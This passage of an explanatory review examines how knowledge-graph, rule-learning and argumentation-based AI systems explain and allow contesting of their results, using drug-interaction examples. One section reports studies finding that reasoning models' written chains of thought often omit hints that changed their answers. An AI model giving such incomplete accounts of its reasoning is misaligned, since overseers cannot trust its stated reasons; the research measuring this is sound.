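
Checks of this kind can become circular when the same graph supplies the evidence and is used to score the result. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a legal assistant, LEX Chat, that searched a collection of legal texts and had its citations scored against a graph extracted from the same collection. With a sparse version of the graph, LEX Chat beat every independent system, and an earlier version of the paper presented this as evidence for retrieval. With a denser graph, its lead over the weakest system shrank to 0.011. The revised paper excludes LEX Chat from the comparison because the score could not distinguish well-grounded citations from the effect of using the same collection for both search and scoring.

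### Changing one triple at a time

Replacing a whole subgraph shows that something in it mattered, but a pharmacist needs to know which triple to correct. KG-SMILE, a method published in 2025, estimates this by removing different parts of the graph, asking the model again each time and measuring how similar the new answer is to the original. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

s ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

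Here s is the similarity, and zᵢ is 1 if part i was in the graph and 0 if it wasn't. A large weight wᵢ means the answer tended to change when part i was missing. If the model answers from memory, all these weights should be close to zero, whatever path the interface displays.

The formula adds up a separate effect for each triple, but reasoning along a path needs several triples together. Suppose a model can conclude that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels either by combining t1 ("clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4") with t2 ("CYP3A4 metabolises simvastatin") or by reading t3, which states the conclusion directly. If all eight combinations of the three triples are tried and weighted equally, the best-fitting weights are 0.25 for t1, 0.25 for t2 and 0.75 for t3, with w₀ = 0. For a prompt with only t1 and t2, the formula predicts a similarity of 0.5, but the model gives the full answer. Rudin's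 objection to explaining one model with a simpler one applies here, because the user can't see where the formula is wrong.

The individual reruns are more trustworthy than the formula. If deleting t3 leaves the answer unchanged but deleting both t3 and t1 removes it, the pharmacist has learned something definite about how this model answers this question. But fifty triples have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about a quadrillion, so any practical method has to sample them and may never test the pair whose deletion changes the answer.

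Some methods described as counterfactual don't change the graph. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found that systems with graph retrieval often give confident answers from incomplete subgraphs. Their remedy includes two counterfactual prompts. One tells the model to assume that its answer was wrong because the retrieved material was poor, and the other tells it to assume that it used the material badly. The system then raises or lowers its confidence depending on how much the answers agree. This may give better confidence scores, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the graph. A model that remembers clarithromycin could repeat it under all three prompts, and the agreement would look like strong support from the graph.

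### Comparison with written chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. They then took the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

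Chen and colleagues looked for influences that the text omits, whereas removing a path tests for displayed material that had no influence. Graph explanations can fail in both ways. When a model fills a gap in a path from memory, the display omits something that influenced the answer. Such omissions can occur even without a language model. Nasir and colleagues built a rule-based system that flags unusual reactions to company announcements in share price or trading volume. For two of its 21 findings, the displayed evidence left out the trading volume, which was why the rule had selected them. The graphs had passed their structural checks, and the researchers found the omission by testing whether the displayed evidence alone satisfied the rule.

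Later work on chains of thought is more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2025 that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without writing out the steps. Canedo's results fit this pattern, because on questions the models couldn't answer unaided, hardly any of their correct answers stayed correct without the right facts. The answer is therefore most likely to depend on the displayed path when the facts are new, private or obscure, and least likely to for textbook facts such as the clarithromycin interaction.

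To test whether an answer depends on the path shown, someone has to change the path and rerun the model. This is easier with a path than with a chain of thought, because a program can delete or replace a single triple and everyone can agree on what changed. Editing a paragraph of reasoning is less precise, because the sentences refer to one another and the model may restore what the editor removed.

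### What the network's internals could show

All these tests change the input and observe the output, so they can't show how the model combined a triple with what it had learned in training. Interpretability research studies the computation in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had followed a path that no external graph recorded. In the drug example, similar methods might show, without changing the prompt, whether "clarithromycin" came from the part of the network that copies names out of the prompt or the part that recalls stored facts, and why the model gave little weight to erythromycin. Such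 analysis is still laborious, and Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams also describe a simplified replacement for the model, so they had to check their findings by intervening on the original.

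## Predicting missing triples with learned models

Suppose the graph describes the antibiotic erythromycin in detail but lacks the true triple "erythromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4", perhaps because no document in the collection states it or because the extracting model missed it. The drug rule then gives no warning about taking erythromycin with simvastatin. Most large graphs have many such gaps.

*Link prediction* tries to fill in missing triples. A model learns patterns from the triples already in the graph, then ranks the possible answers to an incomplete triple, such as "erythromycin – inhibits – ?". The result is an educated guess, unlike a reasoner's conclusion.

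### How a model scores a triple

An embedding model represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers. TransE, a simple one from 2013, treats a relation as a step that leads from the subject to the object. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, give its score as

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖,

where h, r and t are the lists for the subject, relation and object, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The best possible score is 0. Training adjusts the numbers so that known triples score higher than made-up ones.

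In an invented example with two numbers per list, "inhibits" is (3, 1), CYP3A4 is (4, 3), and CYP2D6, another enzyme, is (1, 4).

| Candidate triple | Subject | Subject + "inhibits" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| erythromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4 | (1.2, 1.9) | (4.2, 2.9) | −0.22 |
| erythromycin – inhibits – CYP2D6 | (1.2, 1.9) | (4.2, 2.9) | −3.38 |
| azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4 | (1.5, 2.4) | (4.5, 3.4) | −0.64 |

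If the system accepts every triple that scores at least −1, it fills the gap correctly but also accepts the false triple about azithromycin. This mistake is likely because the two antibiotics are chemically related and treat similar infections, so they appear in similar triples and get similar numbers. Real models use far longer lists of numbers, which a pharmacist couldn't interpret.

A *graph neural network* computes each entity's numbers in layers. Each layer combines an entity's current numbers with those of its neighbours, using separate weights for each relation. After two layers, the numbers for erythromycin depend on everything within two links of it. A scoring function like the one above then rates pairs of entities.

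*Rule learners* produce readable rules instead. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, describe how AnyBURL, a leading one, takes random walks through the graph and replaces the names along the way with variables. One walk might show that clarithromycin is similar to telithromycin, which inhibits CYP3A4, and that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 too. This suggests the rule

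isSimilarTo(x, z) ∧ inhibits(z, y) → inhibits(x, y).

The rule's confidence is the share of its predictions that the graph already contains. If it predicts 40 triples and the graph has 24 of them, the confidence is 0.6. This measure makes the closed-world assumption that the other 16 are false. AMIE, another rule learner, counts a missing triple as false only if the graph lists some other enzyme that the drug inhibits. If 10 of the 16 concern drugs for which the graph lists no inhibited enzyme, AMIE ignores them and the confidence rises to 24/30, or 0.8.

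This rule would also predict that azithromycin inhibits CYP3A4, but here a pharmacist can see the reason and object that similar antibiotics don't always affect the same enzymes.

### Once the prediction is in the graph

In the formal account by Morris and colleagues, every triple that reaches the threshold becomes an ordinary fact, and the output contains no scores. If a system stores that output, the predicted triple "azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4" looks the same as one that someone took from a drug label. The justification for a warning then lists it alongside established facts.

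A predicted triple has no source sentence, so its record has to identify the model and its version, the score and the threshold. The provenance formats described earlier can hold all of these. Leaving the triple unasserted until a person has confirmed it also helps, because no rule can use it before then. The score alone is not very informative, because −0.64 is a distance and not a probability. A pharmacist would learn more from how often earlier predictions with similar scores were right.

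Without such records, the error can also reinforce itself, because the false triple becomes training data for the next model trained on the graph.

### Rules against embeddings

Researchers measure accuracy by hiding some known triples and checking how highly a model ranks the missing entity. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank. If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53.

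Eiter and colleagues published the newest AnyBURL scores in October 2026 but didn't include embedding scores for comparison. So the table compares the AnyBURL scores with those of the best of five embedding models in two studies from 2020. Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla tested the first two datasets, and Safavi and Koutra tested the third.

| Dataset | AnyBURL (MRR) | Best embedding model (MRR) |
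|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, general facts from Freebase | 0.332 | 0.357 |
| WN18RR, relations between English words | 0.496 | 0.475 |
| CoDEx-M, general facts from Wikidata | 0.320 | 0.337 |

The differences are small, and AnyBURL is ahead on one dataset. Some graph neural networks score higher than both. NBFNet (2021) reached 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR.

None of these scores would justify storing predictions unchecked. On FB15k-237, AnyBURL ranks the hidden answer first only 24.7% of the time. (Some of its other first choices may be true facts that the graph also lacks.)

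Each AnyBURL rule is readable on its own, but AnyBURL produces about six million rules for FB15k-237, which has only 272,115 training triples. Eiter and colleagues say that no expert could realistically review so many. They tested deleting most of the rules. On WN18RR, the 64 rules with the most correct predictions in training, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon, still reached an MRR of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set of roughly 70,000. On FB15k-237, keeping a similar fraction left 5,338 rules, and the MRR fell from 0.332 to 0.200.

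Performance depends on which rules are kept. When the researchers kept only the 1% of WN18RR rules with the highest confidence by AMIE's measure, the MRR dropped to 0.058, because many of those rules are almost always right but rarely apply.

### Explaining a prediction afterwards

An embedding model's score comes without a reason, so researchers have built separate programs to find one. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) defines a *necessary* explanation as the smallest set of training triples that lowers the prediction's rank the most when the triples are removed and the model is retrained. For the erythromycin prediction, that set might be the single triple recording that erythromycin is similar to clarithromycin.

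Retraining the model for every possible set would take far too long, so the programs estimate the effect. Lonardi and colleagues checked the estimates of four programs on 50 predictions that the embedding model ComplEx had ranked first. They removed each explanation, retrained the model and looked at the prediction's new rank.

| Program | Triples removed, on average | Predictions still ranked first |
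|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% |
| Kelpie, limited to one triple | 1 | 78% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% |

So even with the most effective program, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first without the triples that supposedly explained them. A program may have chosen the wrong triples, or the prediction may have had enough other support. Either way, a pharmacist who deleted the "explanation" to correct the prediction would usually fail.

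Another approach looks for a path between the two entities, such as erythromycin – is similar to – clarithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4. Such a path is easy to read, though it may not convince a clinician. But some systems find the path with a separate rule learner after making the prediction, so the path may be a good argument for the prediction without being the reason for its score. *MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya et al., 2024) mentions one such system, which predicts which diseases a drug could treat.

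When a model makes predictions by applying rules, the explanation can be a record of how it reached the prediction. In *From Explanations to Interventions*, Yu and Ha (2026) used such records from TLogic, which learns rules from dated facts, to find which past facts to edit so that TLogic would rank a chosen alternative first. In one case, changing the date of a stated intention to negotiate changed which partner TLogic predicted for a consultation. On two datasets, searches that used the records had success rates 60 and 83 percentage points higher than searches that ignored them.

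### Rules read off a trained model

Neural-LP and DRUM seem to combine readable rules with neural network training. They learn numerical weights for possible rules, and a program then lists the rules with the highest weights. A list is *sound* if the model predicts everything the rules derive, on any graph, and *complete* if the rules derive everything the model predicts. It is *faithful* to the model if it is both. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) showed that rules read off Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete.

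In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in DRUM and traced it to counting. In their example, a model adds 1 for each flu patient Alice has met and predicts that she has flu if the total exceeds 1.5, so it needs two such contacts. The natural rule to extract is "if x has met z, and z has flu, then x has flu", with a weight of 1. If the program lists only rules with weights above 1.5, it omits this one and leaves the prediction unexplained. If it lowers the limit, it includes a rule that predicts flu after a single contact, unlike the model. An accurate rule has to state that the two patients are different people, which the plain rule language cannot express.

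When the limit was high enough to guarantee soundness, the listed rules derived at most 6.25% of DRUM's predictions on 12 benchmark datasets. Someone who read the rules would learn something true about the model but would find no reason for its other predictions.

Wang and colleagues also gave two methods for getting faithful rules. The general one adds "z₁ and z₂ are different" conditions, but it can be too slow to use. The simpler one changes the model to take the largest value wherever DRUM adds values up, so that it can't count. The rules whose weight exceeds the prediction threshold are then provably faithful, and extracting them took less than three minutes. The simpler model's F1 stayed within two points of DRUM's on seven of 13 datasets and rose on one. It fell by 6 to 14 points on the four taken from WN18RR, and from 85.4 to 31.9 on one small dataset.

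Morris and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for graph neural networks under two main conditions. The network's weights can't be negative, and its score must never fall when the numbers used to compute it rise. Adding a triple to the graph then never removes a prediction. To test the drug rule, a program can give the network a tiny graph with one "inhibits" triple and one "metabolises" triple. If the network predicts "raises the level of" for this graph, it will make the same prediction in every larger graph that contains the pattern. The program also has to test the cases where two variables stand for the same thing. If the network takes the maximum over each entity's neighbours, a program can also extract a complete set of rules. TransE can't meet the second condition because it subtracts the object's numbers.

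Banning negative weights makes exceptions hard to learn. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks that average over neighbours. On data generated partly from rules with an "unless" condition, the ban cut accuracy from 86.2% to 71.6%, but accuracy rose on three standard benchmarks.

They also found that a faithful account of a model can be alarming. Networks that classified the people and things in a simulated university with 91.5% accuracy had learned rules such as "everything is a publication". They learned this rule because no links in the data point to publications, and the test set didn't expose the error. An approximate explanation might have hidden the problem by offering a more sensible rule.

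### Right answers from wrong meanings

Some systems have correct rules from the start but learn what the symbols in them refer to. A neural network turns an image into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and fixed rules turn the symbols into a decision. Developers usually train the network only on whether the decision is right, because labelling every symbol is expensive. The network can then assign the wrong symbols and still produce the right decision, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls a *reasoning shortcut*. For example, if the rule is "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", a car can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time.

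The car's explanation, "I stopped for a red light", is then false, although the rule is correct and the system applied it. The confusion becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose an emergency vehicle may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. If a pedestrian were present, the same network would report only a red light, and the vehicle would drive towards the person.

Their simplest example trains a network on two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network is given the images and the totals but not the digits. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings get both totals right, but only one is correct. A network could read 4 as 6, 5 as 3, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would score 100% in training but then add 4 and 2 to get 10.

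More varied sums rule out many wrong readings, and labels for a few symbols can too. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes a method that uses one labelled image per digit. But Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues say in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) that the only sure general remedy is to label the symbols themselves. They also provide a program that counts a task's possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

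DeLong and colleagues found a related problem in MARS, their system for predicting which biological processes a drug sets off. MARS follows paths through proteins in a knowledge graph, guided by rules that describe how drugs work. The graph had 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins, 86 processes and 1,622 known links between drugs and processes. Many of the correct predictions depended on how many links a node had, not on the biology in the rules. With so few processes to choose from, a system can often be right by picking the best-connected ones.

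To investigate, the researchers made a copy of the graph in which they swapped the links but kept the number at each node. This scrambles the biology, so any success on the copy can't come from real mechanisms. They also made a sparser version that kept 10,000 of the 86,786 interactions between proteins, removing links between the most connected proteins first. After they dealt with the shortcut, MARS performed about as well as the best existing models, and its paths agreed better with known mechanisms. But a curated database gave the mechanism for only 48 of the 1,622 links, so most of MARS's paths can't be checked against a reference.

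## Contesting a result by changing facts, rules or weights

Suppose a hospital's system warns doctors against prescribing azithromycin with simvastatin, and a pharmacist thinks the warning is wrong. The mistake could be in a fact, a rule or a weight. Which one it is determines how to correct it and how many other results the correction may change.

| Mistake in | Example | Correction | Results that may change |
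|---|---|---|---|
| A source | The manufacturer has replaced the label | Withdraw the triples taken from the old label | All that used those triples |
| The reading of a source | The label states that azithromycin does *not* inhibit CYP3A4 | Withdraw the triple | Every warning derived from it |
| A merged entity | One node stands for both azithromycin and erythromycin | Split the node and sort its triples | All those about either drug |
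| A rule | The rule ignores the dose | Add a condition | Every warning from that rule |
| An ontology term | "Inhibits" covers weak inhibitors as well as strong ones | Divide it into two relations | All that depend on "inhibits" |
| The facts of the case | The patient stopped taking simvastatin last month | Update the patient's record | This patient's only |

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes objections to an output, to the reasoning behind that output, and to the model as a whole. Its example is a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal without knowing the reason for it. Someone who can read the rules could object more precisely that parental leave shouldn't count as a career break. A regulator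 could challenge the definition without having a particular applicant in mind. Leofante and colleagues argue that a challenge needs grounds and that the system needs a means of redress, such as adding an exception to the rule.

### From objection to new result

The azithromycin warning exists because a model dropped a "not" while reading a label. The pharmacist's objection might proceed like this:

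1. The pharmacist opens the warning and finds the triples and rules behind it, including "azithromycin – inhibits – CYP3A4".
2. The triple's provenance record leads to the sentence "Azithromycin does not inhibit CYP3A4."
3. The pharmacist marks the triple as a misreading and cites the sentence as grounds. A second person confirms the mistake.
4. The system stops asserting the triple but keeps the record of the faulty extraction, together with the objection and both names.
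5. The reasoner runs again. It no longer derives the warning about simvastatin, or the warnings about azithromycin with other drugs that CYP3A4 metabolises.
6. The system stores the correction, so that the next extraction run can't restore the triple by dropping the same "not".

Step 5 works because the reasoner uses only the graph and the rules. A conclusion disappears if every derivation of it used the withdrawn triple, and a provenance polynomial can show in advance whether that is the case. The warning could still remain if the reasoner stored its conclusions in the graph, so the system has to delete those as well. It could also remain if a link-prediction model had independently added the same false triple, and that prediction would need its own correction.

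Deleting the triple does not guarantee that a language model will stop giving the warning, because the model may reproduce it from its training. The pharmacist could add the opposite fact to the prompt, but would have to ask the question again to find out whether that removed the warning.

### Weighing evidence that conflicts

The label settles the dispute about azithromycin. Other disputes have good reasons on both sides, and a rule that either applies or doesn't is a poor way to weigh them. Suppose an 80-year-old who takes 10 mg of atorvastatin a day needs clarithromycin, and the doctor has to decide whether the patient can continue the atorvastatin. An *argumentation framework* represents the question as a graph in which arguments attack or support one another. The scores in this example are invented:

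| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient can continue atorvastatin | Claim | 0.5 |
| The dose is below the 20 mg threshold | Supports the claim | 0.7 |
| The patient has had muscle pain on a statin before | Attacks the claim | 0.6 |
| Muscle damage is more likely at this age | Attacks the claim | 0.5 |

The *base score* expresses how convincing an argument is by itself, from 0 to 1. A calculation then combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. DF-QuAD, a widely used method from 2016, first combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another. For arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ, the combined strength is

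1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. Let vₐ be the combined strength of the attackers, vₛ that of the supporters and v₀ the claim's base score. The claim's final strength is

- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

Here vₐ = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and vₛ = 0.7, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the system accepts only claims above 0.5, it rejects this one and advises stopping the atorvastatin.

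The pharmacist then learns that the earlier muscle pain came from a sports injury and lowers the muscle-pain argument's score from 0.6 to 0.2. This makes vₐ = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The advice is now to continue the atorvastatin.

The pharmacist could instead keep the 0.6 and add a new argument, "The pain came from a sports injury", that attacks the one about muscle pain. If the new argument has a strength of two-thirds, it lowers the muscle-pain argument from 0.6 to 0.2, and the claim again ends at 0.55. This takes slightly more work, but the graph then includes the reason for the change.

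Anyone can repeat this arithmetic, but small changes in a score can have unexpectedly large effects. The advice changes when the score for muscle pain passes 0.4, so a patient's treatment could depend on whether someone entered 0.39 or 0.41. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose the principle that small changes in the evidence should not cause large reversals in a ranking. They say it is unclear whether existing methods satisfy it.

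The framework also counts a repeated argument as extra evidence. If it listed the argument about age twice in different words, vₐ would go back up to 0.8 after the pharmacist's correction, and the claim would fall to 0.45 again. An attacker with a strength of 1 makes vₐ equal to 1 whatever the strengths of the other attackers, so correcting those would have no effect. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system that builds such frameworks with language models, rules out base scores of exactly 0 or 1, partly because extreme scores can overwhelm the rest of the graph.

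### Argumentative language models

Writing a framework by hand for every question would take too long, so researchers have language models do it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use three steps to decide whether a claim is true:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
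2. In separate prompts, the model states how confident it is in each argument, and these numbers become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The third step doesn't involve the language model, so the framework shows exactly how the scores led to the verdict. In one example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false, mainly because an attacking argument that contained a fallacy had a score of 0.9. When the researchers lowered that score to 0.5, the label changed to true.

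Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding a supporting argument or raising the score of one can't weaken a claim, and adding an opposing argument or raising the score of one can't strengthen it. A user who objects in a chat has no such assurance about how the model will respond. Under DF-QuAD, an edit may still change nothing, for example when another attacker already has a strength of 1. Another method of calculation, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of these properties.

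The researchers tested accuracy on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. These are the results for the medical claims, using one argument on each side:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 74% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 85% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 62% | 74% |
| Arguments, with the model scoring the claim first | 71% | 83% |

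Accuracy was much lower when the arguments alone determined the verdict. Letting the model score the claim first recovered most of the lost accuracy and helped in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. But that score is the model's direct opinion of the claim, with no supporting argument, so readers can see the score but not a reason for it.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the same approach into a web tool where people can change scores, add arguments and upload documents they trust.

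Newer models lose less accuracy when they write out arguments. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that shows an argument map beside each answer. In tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three sets of questions, accuracy with maps of the kind described above ranged from 5.1 points below ordinary chain of thought to 1.4 points above it.

But in Glassbox the language model writes the answer, and an edit to the map doesn't determine what it writes. In the published example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request this month to review a paper, and the map rates accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the score for having enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, and arithmetic alone immediately raises the rating to 52%. The researcher then submits the edit with a note, and the model can either adopt it or defend its original map. It adopts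 the edit and also drops an argument about other commitments, which brings the rating to 63%. The last 11 points therefore came from the model's response to the note. Nowak and colleagues say that a map shows the model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

Freedman and colleagues' system builds a new framework for every claim, so someone has to correct the same bad argument each time the model uses it. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this *local* contestation. Under *global* contestation, a correction made for one case also improves the results for others.

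Their system, ArgEval, makes this possible by building the frameworks in advance. The researchers applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four clinical guidelines and listed the possible treatments, and the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, the model wrote arguments for and against, scored them, and stated when each applies. For example, an argument against a treatment might apply only to patients in poor general condition.

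The model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from a patient's description. An ordinary program then removes the arguments whose conditions those facts don't meet, and DF-QuAD calculates a strength for each treatment. All patients share the same nine frameworks, so changing an argument's score affects every patient the argument applies to.

The test used 360 short patient descriptions, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of general health, three tumour locations and two sexes. Each description was paired with nine treatments, giving 3,240 recommendations to check. The correct labels ("recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended") came from a set of rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed, not from decisions about real patients. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the labels.

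| System | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New framework for every patient (four settings) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval (eight settings) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

ArgEval produced the highest result of all, but its results varied widely between settings. The worst came from having the model score each treatment before any arguments were taken into account. Scoring first had helped Freedman and colleagues, whose model scored the claim in question, but ArgEval's model has to score a treatment without any information about the patient. The other settings had no consistent effect. With gpt-oss-20b, for example, giving the model a template for its arguments raised the match rate from 69.1% to 80.1% when the frameworks had one layer of arguments, but lowered it from 84.9% to 70.1% when they had two.

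The measure is also lenient because the score ranges for the three labels overlap. A strength of 0.6 matches both "recommended" and "maybe recommended". If the ranges include their endpoints, a strength of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels. In the better settings, any treatment to which no argument applies has a strength of 0.5.

### One contested case

To test global contestation, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with an 80.1% match rate and examined its advice for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and high-dose radiotherapy, above a suitable chemotherapy drug.

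For the radiotherapy, the framework already contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better on a lower dose, but the arguments in favour outweighed it. The researchers raised the scores of the two opposing arguments and lowered those of the four supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the arguments were right, but the model hadn't recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

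These edits corrected the advice for this patient and raised the match rate for the whole set from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 recommendations. ArgEval's match rate was then about the same as that from asking the same model directly (87.84% against 87.75%), but ArgEval used far less computation because the model doesn't have to reason about each patient and treatment separately.

The result shows that one correction can improve recommendations for many patients, but it probably overstates how many a correction would improve in a hospital. A third of the test patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a single rewritten description could help 120 of them. The researchers chose the case and the version of ArgEval, made the corrections themselves, and measured the improvement on the set that the case came from. A doctor who picked a less typical case, or misjudged the scores, might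 have improved little or made other recommendations worse.

The new radiotherapy scores also have a more predictable effect than the new descriptions. Anyone can calculate the scores' effect from the frameworks and the extracted facts. The descriptions are instructions to a language model, and they work only if the model follows them for each new patient.

### Computing which change would alter a result

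A person may know that a result is wrong without knowing which number to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding which to change. In the frameworks it uses, each link has a weight from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength of the argument the link comes from. The weight expresses how relevant the argument is, whereas the base score expresses how believable it is. The pharmacist might fully believe that the patient had muscle pain but think it matters little. Reducing the weight of the link from the muscle pain argument from 1 to one-third has the same effect as lowering that argument's base score from 0.6 to 0.2.

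The algorithm calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight. In the original atorvastatin example, where every weight is 1, the sensitivities are:

| Link to the claim | Change in strength per unit of weight |
|---|---|
| Dose below the threshold | +0.35 |
| Earlier muscle pain | −0.15 |
| Age | −0.10 |

Raising the first weight would strengthen the claim, but that weight is already at its maximum. The algorithm therefore lowers the other two, reducing the one for muscle pain faster, then recalculates and repeats until it reaches the target.

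Yin and colleagues also prove which targets are possible. The claim is strongest when the attacks have no weight and weakest when the support has none, and it can reach any value in between. The atorvastatin claim can range from 0.10 to 0.85. On random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, the algorithm reached a target in the middle of the range every time, usually in a fraction of a second.

Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for changes to base scores that put several outcomes in a desired order. For a loan application, the aim might be to make "accept" stronger than "reject". They also limit which scores the search may change, which greatly affects how often it succeeds. They tested random graphs with four or five layers of arguments and 3 or 8 outcomes in the last layer. The search found the desired order in 0% to 3% of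 the graphs when it could change only scores in the first layer, 24% to 87% when it could change only those in the layers between the first and last, and 99% to 100% when it could change every score.

The facts of a case would usually enter in the first layer, so the results suggest that someone allowed to dispute only those facts, as Loomis was with his COMPAS score, may have little influence on the outcome. The results are only suggestive, because real frameworks are less tangled than these random ones, and a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists.

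*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a method for resolving conflicts among the facts used by programs that work out causes from data. The method drops the set of facts that carries the lowest penalty for removal. A user who disagrees can raise the penalty for dropping a particular fact or require the method to keep it. The method also calculates how much higher the lowest possible penalty is when that fact is kept than when it is dropped. A small difference means the choice was close, which is useful to know before disputing it.

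### Scores and arguments from a language model

An obvious objection is that the calculation is transparent but its inputs come from an opaque model. Bąba and Chudziak point out in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) that systems like Freedman and colleagues' never check the base scores, or whether a link should be an attack or a support. In the original atorvastatin example, recording the patient's age as a support would raise the claim from 0.45 to about 0.63 and reverse the advice, even though the calculation would still be correct.

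Some evidence also suggests that models are poor judges of arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of arguments for and against a position with the opinions the models then expressed. The ratings and opinions were only weakly or moderately related for most models, and no model was as consistent as the human participants.

Checking the framework with another model helps only partly. Bąba and Chudziak gave Gemini 3.7 Flash 112 argument graphs that people had annotated, along with copies into which they had inserted structural faults, such as arguments that support each other in a circle. The model found almost all of the faults, but it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of them it gave a different answer when the question was repeated. An ordinary program found every fault with no false alarms, in about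 a millisecond per graph. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running exact checks first, using language models only for questions those checks can't settle, and having people decide the rest. People would then have to decide whether an argument deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.2.

ARGORA averages three scores, for relevance, evidence and logic. This may smooth out random variation, but the same model supplies all three and could make the same mistake in each. A better reply to the objection is that people can at least correct the scores. A pharmacist who sees "muscle damage is more likely at this age" listed in favour of continuing the drug will notice that something is wrong, whereas a plain answer from a language model wouldn't show that link. This only helps if someone reads the framework, and it doesn't help with arguments that the model left out.

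### Steering a result

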